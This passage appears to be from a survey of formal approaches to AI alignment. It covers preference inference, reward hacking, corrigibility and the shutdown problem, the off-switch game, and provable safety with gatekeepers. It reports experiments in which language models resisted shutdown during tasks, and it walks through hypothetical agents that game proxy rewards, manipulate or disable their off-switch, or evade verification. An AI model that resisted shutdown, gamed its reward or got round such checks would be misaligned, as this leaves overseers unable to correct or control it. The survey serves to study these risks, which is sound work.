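The observer had to know that the AI wanted to cure patients. Without that knowledge, she can't rule out an AI that wants patients to stay ill but always picks the action that serves its goal worst, because it would make exactly the same choices. So would a competent AI that wants patients to stay ill but has every cure rate backwards and thinks A cures 10% of carriers. She could expose the mistaken AI by telling it which treatment will work, but no experiment on the first AI's choices would distinguish it from one that wants to cure patients.

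Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $P$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $P(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. An AI that guesses the reward therefore risks pursuing the wrong one. Whatever it does, there is a possible reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

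Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both barely changes this length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite. Some absurd explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.

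A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behavior would have to include the size of this bias and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally. Their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

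People nevertheless guess one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as a mistake. A developer could supply some of these, for example that people who regret a purchase probably made a mistake. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't justify such assumptions, but a few simple ones might be enough. A language model presumably picks up many of them from human writing, though no theorem shows that it picks up the right ones.

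### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

If developers can't write down the true reward, they train on a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected true reward and proxy reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call the rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

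$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In that case, an improvement on the proxy could make things worse in reality.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the rewards aren't hackable, because the proxy ranks one plan above another only if the first cleans more of those two rooms, and that gain at least makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

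This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy scores the first higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose any policy, including randomized ones, the proxy and the true reward are hackable unless the proxy is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, and the policies can vary in every direction, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal.

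This result means that developers can't give an AI a narrow reward such as "clean the attic" and count on it never to conflict with anything else people value. But the definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and neglect the dishes. That possibility would make its rewards hackable, even though it endangers no one. So a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether a given proxy will cause trouble.

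One way to weaken the requirement is to limit the robot to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues present a theorem that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs an extra condition, because it fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. Any two non-constant rewards then rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite order.

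Another option is to weaken the requirement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its method of correcting a proxy avoids hacking. The definition is closer to what a developer worries about, but somebody still has to judge the true reward well enough to know that the correlation exists.

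An AI that plans inside an imperfect world model faces a similar danger, because a plan can look better in the model and be worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this too is unavoidable when policies can vary freely, but also shows how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$. The model and reality can't reverse the order of two plans by more than 1 point each as long as the agent plans no further ahead than about

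$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}$$

steps. With an error of 1% this is 11 steps, and with 0.01% it is 101. A model recovered from an agent's behaviour is also only approximate, so people who planned with it would face the same limit.

### Do different minds share concepts?

Even a goal that everyone agrees on depends on concepts such as health or consent. If an AI uses completely different concepts, its developers may be unable to specify what they want it to protect. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

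Latents are variables that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a latent for two chunks of the gas that are far apart. Temperature explains everything the chunks have in common, because once you know it, learning the details of one chunk doesn't help you predict the other. You can also work out the temperature from either chunk alone. A latent with both properties is called natural.

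Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob uses some alien latent, but they make the same predictions about both chunks. If Bob's latent explains everything the chunks have in common, it determines the temperature, because both chunks contain that information and his latent must include all the information they share. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each chunk alone determines her latent.

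The theorem still holds with small errors. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the two results differ only about 2% of the time. So either batch nearly determines the other's result, and anyone whose model fully explains what the batches have in common can nearly always work out that result too.

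It is much less clear that the concepts that matter for alignment are natural. Many sets of observations have no natural latent, and nobody has shown that "harm" or "consent" is one. The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions, but an AI more capable than people would presumably make better ones. Even if the AI's variables determine a human concept, extracting it could take an impractical amount of computation. An AI could also share a human concept without sharing the human goal, just as a poisoner can understand health without wanting to protect it.

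### Paying an agent not to mind

If developers can't be sure of an AI's goals, they need to be able to switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this requires in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. In Thorstad's summary (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes.

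They examined an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference. Let $U_N$ be the agent's score for its normal work and $U_S$ its score for shutting down. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a bonus

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}],$$

which makes up exactly for what it loses. A factory robot that expects 100 points from working and 0 from shutting down gets a bonus of 100, so it has no reason to spend even one point on guarding the button.

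The robot also has no reason to give up even one point to repair the button, so it isn't corrigible in the full sense. It may even have a reason to press it. Suppose the robot's work is worth 100 points, but a machine in the factory breaks down half the time and makes the work worth 0. Normally the robot expects 50 points. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the machine breaks, its work is worth 100 whenever the button isn't pressed. The bonus rises to 100, and so does the robot's expected score. Calculating the bonus differently can remove this loophole, but Soares and colleagues found no version that met all their requirements.

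### Thornley's theorems and a reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a less demanding standard, under which an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. In 2024 he proved three theorems showing that agents with ordinary-looking preferences will often fail to meet this standard.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. He also assumes that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, doesn't mind swapping one part of a gamble for another that it values equally, and plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, he assumes that it cares only about results, not about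 whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

That leaves agents that are exactly indifferent, but a small change in the options can break indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and running for a year to make 1,000 widgets. If it prefers 1,001 widgets to 1,000, then by transitivity it prefers the year with 1,001 widgets to shutting down, and it again has a reason to protect itself. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. An agent could rank widgets but have no preference between a short run and a long one, and a few extra widgets wouldn't change that. It would then choose between run lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues have since tried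 to train language models to choose randomly in this way, in an April 2026 paper that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

Thorstad replies that the theorem doesn't make dangerous resistance likely. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat food it has found in the street but drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating the food until someone asks it not to, and then prefers dropping it. An agent could treat shutdown requests the same way. The example explains obedience well, but it is less reassuring about whether an agent would try to avoid being asked, since a dog with these preferences might learn to eat where it can't hear its owner.

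Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence too thin to support claims about catastrophe. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, models solving maths problems learned that their next request for a problem would shut them down. The three most capable of the thirteen models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so the resistance may have been partly due to confusion about what the models were supposed to do. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make agents considerably worse at their tasks, so developers should find out how serious the resistance is before adopting such solutions.

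Another way to avoid resistance is to give the agent the primary goal of being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests doing this and setting things up so that only a dangerously capable system could achieve the goal. But such a system might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer wants to rule this out, which requires a definition of "off" that covers what the system leaves behind.

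### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot lets people switch it off because it is uncertain about exactly what they want. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of saving its owner 10 hours and a 30% chance of wasting 10. Acting immediately saves an expected 4 hours. Waiting for the owner's decision saves an expected 7, provided the owner knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off only if it is bad.

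If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7 - 10e$ hours, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 30%. In general, this robot should wait only if the owner's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the plan being bad. If it is 99% sure the plan is good, then by its own estimate it should not consult an owner who is wrong 2% of the time, even if its confidence is misplaced.

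*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes another weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out. If the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. The paper conjectures that real systems mostly behave as though their goals were settled, so the argument from uncertainty wouldn't apply to them. It also presents Paul Christiano's competing view that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit. Which view is right depends on how training generalises to new situations, and analysing the game can't settle that.

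The game also requires the robot to interpret its owner's decision. Pressing the switch is evidence that a plan is bad only if people usually press it for good reasons. That is an assumption about human rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed the robot can't learn from behaviour alone.

### The cost of agreeing about everything

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree. In his slides *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs and asks how many messages people and AIs must exchange before they approximately agree about every task.

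He proves that with many tasks or many agents, some cases require an impractical amount of communication even if everyone has unlimited computing power. His procedure for reaching agreement takes a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states of a task, so a task with 30 yes-or-no features could need about a billion messages. When the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the procedure's running time grows exponentially with the number of states. In one demanding version, it can need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

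These results are general, but real tasks have structure people can exploit. Nayebi recommends narrowing the range of tasks and training models on human preferences early, so that the models start with beliefs closer to ours. He also notes that society works without agreement on most things. Making a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. Agreement can also be the wrong target, because an AI could reach it by talking people out of their objections.

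Another of Nayebi's 2025 papers, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has a more positive result. His agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task, in strict order of priority. If the task can never add more than 1 point and each failure to defer subtracts 10, the agent will never gain by disobeying. He proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, and that the chance of a violation stays bounded over many steps even if the agent learns its scores imperfectly. But these theorems only help if somebody defines truthfulness and side effects well enough for a computer to score them.

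### Where the difficulty goes

Without a definition of the right goal, theorists often try to prove results that hold for every possible goal or proxy. Those results are mostly negative, because such a large collection nearly always contains a counterexample. To get a positive theorem, they have to add the missing definition as an assumption. Richens and Everitt assume a known goal, the off-switch game assumes an owner whose decisions are informative, and Nayebi assumes a usable score for honesty. Stating these assumptions makes it easier to see what developers still need to supply.

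*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, calls the question of what to align an AI to "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda". The researcher thinks ARC's methods, if they work at all, could train a model either to accept correction or to act on its best guess about what its user would want on reflection. The researcher favours a modest version of the second option, in which the AI helps with what the user wants now, keeps the user safe, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. Developers would still have to reward the AI for making the world better rather than for persuading the user that the world is better. The researcher considers this a real technical problem, but it has no mathematical statement yet.

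Developers may not need a complete definition of human values. Thornley's conditions can be stated without mentioning values, and so can a rule that a program must stop within a second of a command. Correlated proxies require only that training not make things worse than a known starting point. But a partial definition can be dangerous if people forget what it leaves out. For example, an agent that always obeys its off-switch can do plenty of harm before anyone uses the switch, and by then it may have given copies of itself to someone else.

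These problems score best on the five questions when their definitions are modest. Hackability and Thornley's conditions are precise enough to criticise, and critics have already proposed alternatives, whereas there is no accepted definition of a person's true preferences. The theorems match real systems poorly. Most describe an agent with a fixed ranking of outcomes, and nobody knows whether a language model has one. Developers also can't test an agent under every possible intervention, or verify that its doubts about its own plans are reasonable. Tolerance of errors varies a lot. The recovered world model degrades gradually, but one extra widget is enough to destroy an agent's indifference to shutdown.

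Skalse and colleagues advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy under controlled conditions, then check the policy before release. This is sound advice, but a developer could have reached it without the theorem.

A newcomer who wants a well-posed problem could start with MAIS-02 from Levine's list. The problem is to find a version of the Richens–Everitt theorem that works when the observer sees a limited number of sampled actions instead of the agent's exact probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which tasks and finite lists of policies allow a useful world model that never reverses the order of two plans. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by how likely training is to reach a bad pair of policies, which would make their theorem far more relevant to developers. It would be even more valuable to define when a person's approval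 reflects their own judgement and when the AI has manufactured it. Mathematicians could then work on part of the Alignment Research Center's neglected question.

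## Provable guarantees for AI systems acting in the world

Developers may be able to prove that an AI system will never cause certain kinds of harm, even if they can't define everything people want from it. A power company doesn't need a theory of human values to require that an AI controller keep the grid's frequency within limits. Two groups of researchers have proposed making such proofs a condition for running powerful AI. Critics reply that it is much easier to prove something about a program or a model than about the world.

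### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the observation that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Under this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that won't run powerful AI without such a proof, and similar checks on drones, laboratories and factories. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but checking it takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to trust that AI.

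In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro expect that most programs deployed with safety proofs won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code, with proofs that the code meets its specification.

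*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts: a world model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of which effects on them are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier establishes that the AI's actions meet the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. A verifier used this way is often called a gatekeeper.

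The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of their levels are:

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Middle | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
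| High | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| Highest | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: as 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 means the verifier can stop after a finite time and calculate how much it has left uncovered.

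### Three things to prove

Suppose a neural network sends commands to a power station. Engineers might prove that the commands never call for more than 100 megawatts, which is a fact about the network's weights. They might prove that the AI-written program transmitting the commands never crashes, which is a fact about software. Or they might prove that the grid's frequency stays within limits, which is a fact about the physical world. Any of these proofs could be correct while the other two claims are false. For example, a network that never exceeds the 100-megawatt limit can still send a command at the wrong moment and disrupt the grid's frequency.

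Much of the argument over guaranteed safety comes from treating progress on one of these as progress on another.

### Bounding what a network can do

To prove a fact about a network's weights, a verifier usually takes a set of inputs and works out bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron, much as program analysers do for variables. This is fast and never misses a violation, but the intervals can be far too wide. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, so is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and interval arithmetic gives

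$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in [0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1],$$

although the difference is always 0. The intervals don't record that both terms come from the same $x$.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose each layer turns two numbers $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$. Two layers turn them into $2a$ and $2b$, so twenty layers multiply them by 1,024. But if both numbers start between −1 and 1, the computed intervals double in width at every layer and end up about a million times as wide.

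Better verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines in $x$. Between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is simply $x$, so the difference comes out as exactly 0. If $x$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU has a corner at zero, and straight lines can only enclose it:

$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}.$$

The difference now lies between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, which is tighter than the intervals gave but still not exact. The verifier can then split the range at zero. ReLU is a straight line on each half, so the answer is exactly 0 again. With 300 neurons whose inputs could each fall on either side of zero, there are up to $2^{300}$ cases, though good verifiers can often rule out most of them early.

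A standard test case is a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. For most of them, researchers have proved that the network never advises "no action needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For image classifiers, researchers usually try to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels never change the label.

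*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmarks in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition use networks with a few hundred to a few million parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. Most research on neural network verification also covers simpler architectures than the transformers behind language models. Developers can train a network so that its bounds are easier to prove, but the paper cites evidence that this drastically lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

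Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for these tools. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs that treat a computer's numbers as real numbers are irrelevant, because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. This second point is too strong, because a verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding, though this makes loose bounds looser.

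Another problem, besides size, is that it's unclear what one would prove about a chatbot. Robustness to small changes in the input makes sense for a photograph of a cat, which still shows a cat if a few pixels change. But adding the word "not" to a question is also a small change, and it ought to change the answer.

The people who propose guaranteed safety mostly accept this, which is why their plans rely on ordinary code or on a gatekeeper.

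### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute when the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. People sometimes take this to rule out proofs about software.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a forbidden command. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ with its outputs blocked and then sends the forbidden command. The new program sends it exactly when $P$ finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect forbidden commands could also determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

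A gatekeeper doesn't need such a checker, because it can reject every program that arrives without a valid proof, including many safe ones. Programmers can then write code that is easy to prove things about, such as a loop that runs exactly 100 times and therefore ends. The theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about a network with a fixed number of layers. The obstacle there, as with any finite machine, is the amount of computation.

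A program can be safe even if its safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Some defenders of formal proof argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safety property that holds has a proof, but the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every system satisfying the axioms. A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and sends a forbidden command if it finds one, is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program is safe, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody needs to run that program.

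Software is also where specifications are easiest to find. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The old program serves as the specification, since the new one has to do the same thing. A faithful translation would also reproduce the old program's mistakes, so they add a requirement that the new program not have certain kinds of security hole.

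### Can anyone prove things about the world?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, names Andrew Dickson's critique and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantial critiques.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

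Dickson argues that many of the dangers people worry about most can't be ruled out by proof, because biology and social life have no complete set of laws to reason from. Even where the laws are known, predicting what will happen can require far too much computation. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

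A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a complete map at that level of detail would require more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of people's cells. They suggest inferring that state from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty. Dickson thinks this problem deserved more than a footnote because it is often the hardest part of modelling.

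Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. Someone would have to keep inspecting its circuits for defects and hidden changes.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the framework moves the problem into the world model without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

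### How good are the replies?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for $n$ steps if the model is right. Then the AI is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A controller that acts every four seconds takes 21,600 steps a day, so a 99% guarantee for one day requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in two million. Grid engineers might be able to justify such a number from years of records, but nobody has such records for the effects of a new virus on people.

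When there are no good probabilities, the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human beings, because no one can write a model of people that is both accurate and readable. Choosing the set is difficult. If a self-driving car's model allows every pedestrian to jump in front of the car at any moment, the verifier can prove the car safe only when it is parked. But the proof doesn't cover any behaviour the model leaves out, such as a child chasing a ball.

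One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this sort are feasible. That seems too sweeping, since engineers already use such models for aircraft controllers. But another comment on the post raises the harder case of modeling human psychology. A model that allows people to react to a chatbot's message in any way at all is certainly broad enough, but it can't be used to prove that any message is harmless.

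Another reply is that an AI could carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if accurate models of the world are possible, in which case verifiers could have them too. This gives little reassurance, because a verifier's model has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs an accurate model of only one.

The most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Cryptographers benefited greatly from stating their assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds's lists of threats would also make assumptions explicit, with less work. A proof improves on such a list when the assumptions interact in ways that a person reading the list would miss.

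Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but the models give engineers estimates, which they combine with safety margins and inspections. Defenders of the framework say that a bound on the failure rate would often be enough. Dickson replies that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen isn't an interesting guarantee, because one failure could be catastrophic and attackers will look for the cases in which the system fails.

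### Screening DNA and controlling a power grid

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it, and someone could order part of a pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Defenders have since explained that they meant a narrower guarantee, in which a board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. This only involves comparing strings of letters, so programmers could prove it about the machine's software without a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. But the more ambitious version that critics addressed is in the same paper, in another example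 where an AI verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

The approved list is feasible because the board makes the biological judgments. If the board approves a harmful sequence, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct. The list also excludes every new sequence until someone has reviewed it, which seriously hinders researchers who work by trying new ones.

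On a power grid, engineers can prove more about the physical outcome, because they know the relevant physics and can measure the relevant quantities many times a second. The British grid runs at 50 hertz, and its operator normally has to keep the frequency within half a hertz of that. In a very simplified model, the deviation $f$ from 50 changes according to

$$\frac{df}{dt} = u(f) + d,$$

where $u$ is the effect of the controller and $d$ is a disturbance, such as a jump in demand. Suppose $d$ is never larger than 0.1 hertz per second in either direction. If $u(0.5) < -0.1$, the frequency falls whenever it reaches 50.5. If $u(-0.5) > 0.1$, it rises whenever it reaches 49.5. It therefore never leaves the permitted range.

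The controller could be a neural network, and the verifier would have to check its output at only two points. In a real grid with thousands of variables, the two points become a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the verifier has to bound the network's output over the whole surface. The function that defines this surface is called a certificate. Nora Ammann, who directs a research programme on such guarantees for the UK agency ARIA, suggests training neural networks to find certificates. Ammann (2026) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that a certificate can be very hard to find but much easier to check.

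The proof still depends on the limit on $d$. In August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and a large wind farm and a gas plant failed almost simultaneously. The operator held enough reserve to cover the loss of about 1,000 megawatts, but the grid lost nearly 1,900. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to stabilise it. A proof that assumed one large failure at a time would not have applied to this event.

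But the operator could see the assumption fail within seconds, and a backup system was ready. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this arrangement for any guaranteed system, with a monitor that checks the world model's predictions and a switch to a simpler, trusted controller when they go wrong. With DNA, by contrast, an error in the model might go unnoticed until there was an outbreak.

### What ARIA tried

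The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the largest test of these ideas. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and the resulting programme began in mid-2024. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

The original plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for the AI training, with applications due on 1 October 2025.

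ARIA then cancelled that part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA put the £18 million into the mathematical tools instead. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Its stated reason was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

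Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. The change matters because a gatekeeper restrains only an AI whose operator installs it. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, would also protect a water system from an AI that nobody restrains, at least on the connections it covers.

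The programme has produced theoretical work on modelling languages and certificates. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects, including Kosoy's on learning theory, as closed and others as active. In May 2026 ARIA still had money to allocate to applications, and the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it's too early to judge the results.

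In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme into a larger research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note accompanying Dalrymple's original document, the programme keeps its full remit and the move affected no active funding. The reorganisation therefore matters much less than the earlier changes of goal.

It is unclear whether those changes vindicate the critics. ARIA attributed them to the speed of AI progress and didn't concede that physical systems are too hard to model. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and transport as later targets. But ARIA chose to start with software, where the world model is simplest and even Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours formal verification.

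### Which objections better provers have weakened

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software was very expensive because it required highly specialised labour. The 123 libraries that Claude verified show how quickly that has changed. Dickson had expected major AI support for formal verification against serious threats to come only with superintelligence, if at all, but it has come sooner for threats that involve hacking.

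Theorem provers can derive only what follows from a model. If the model omits how a protein affects the lungs, a prover can't recover that fact. Better proofs also can't make up for imprecise measurements. If an error doubles every day, predictions based on a measurement that is off by one part in a million are useless after 20 days. AI might help people run more experiments and build better models, but this scientific work can progress much more slowly than proof.

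Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as the search for proofs scales up, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine both. An attacker can also focus on them, using the same AI abilities to look for events the model leaves out.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competition has, if anything, become stronger. Explicit software probably won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using neural networks for those. Restricting an AI to answering questions doesn't help much either, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out automatically. A gatekeeper could check each action, but only if the user had one.

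### Where a mathematician could help

These guarantees do best on the five questions where engineers already have standards. A critic can accept "the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" as a definition, but not "the chatbot never gives harmful advice". The theorems match software well, small controllers fairly well and large language models hardly at all. Operators can monitor an assumption about disturbances on a grid, but not one about diseases that nobody has seen. The bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ weakens gradually under random errors, but an attacker who finds the model's one mistake can exploit it every time. Proofs about software can already change what companies deploy, and proofs about AI controllers could change what grid operators deploy.

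One mathematical problem is how to combine certificates. Suppose two controllers are each safe alone, but each disturbs the other. A deviation of size $x$ in the first causes one of up to $bx$ in the second, and a deviation of size $y$ in the second adds up to $ay$ to the first. If an outside shock contributes 1 to the first, then $x \le 1 + abx$, and when $ab < 1$,

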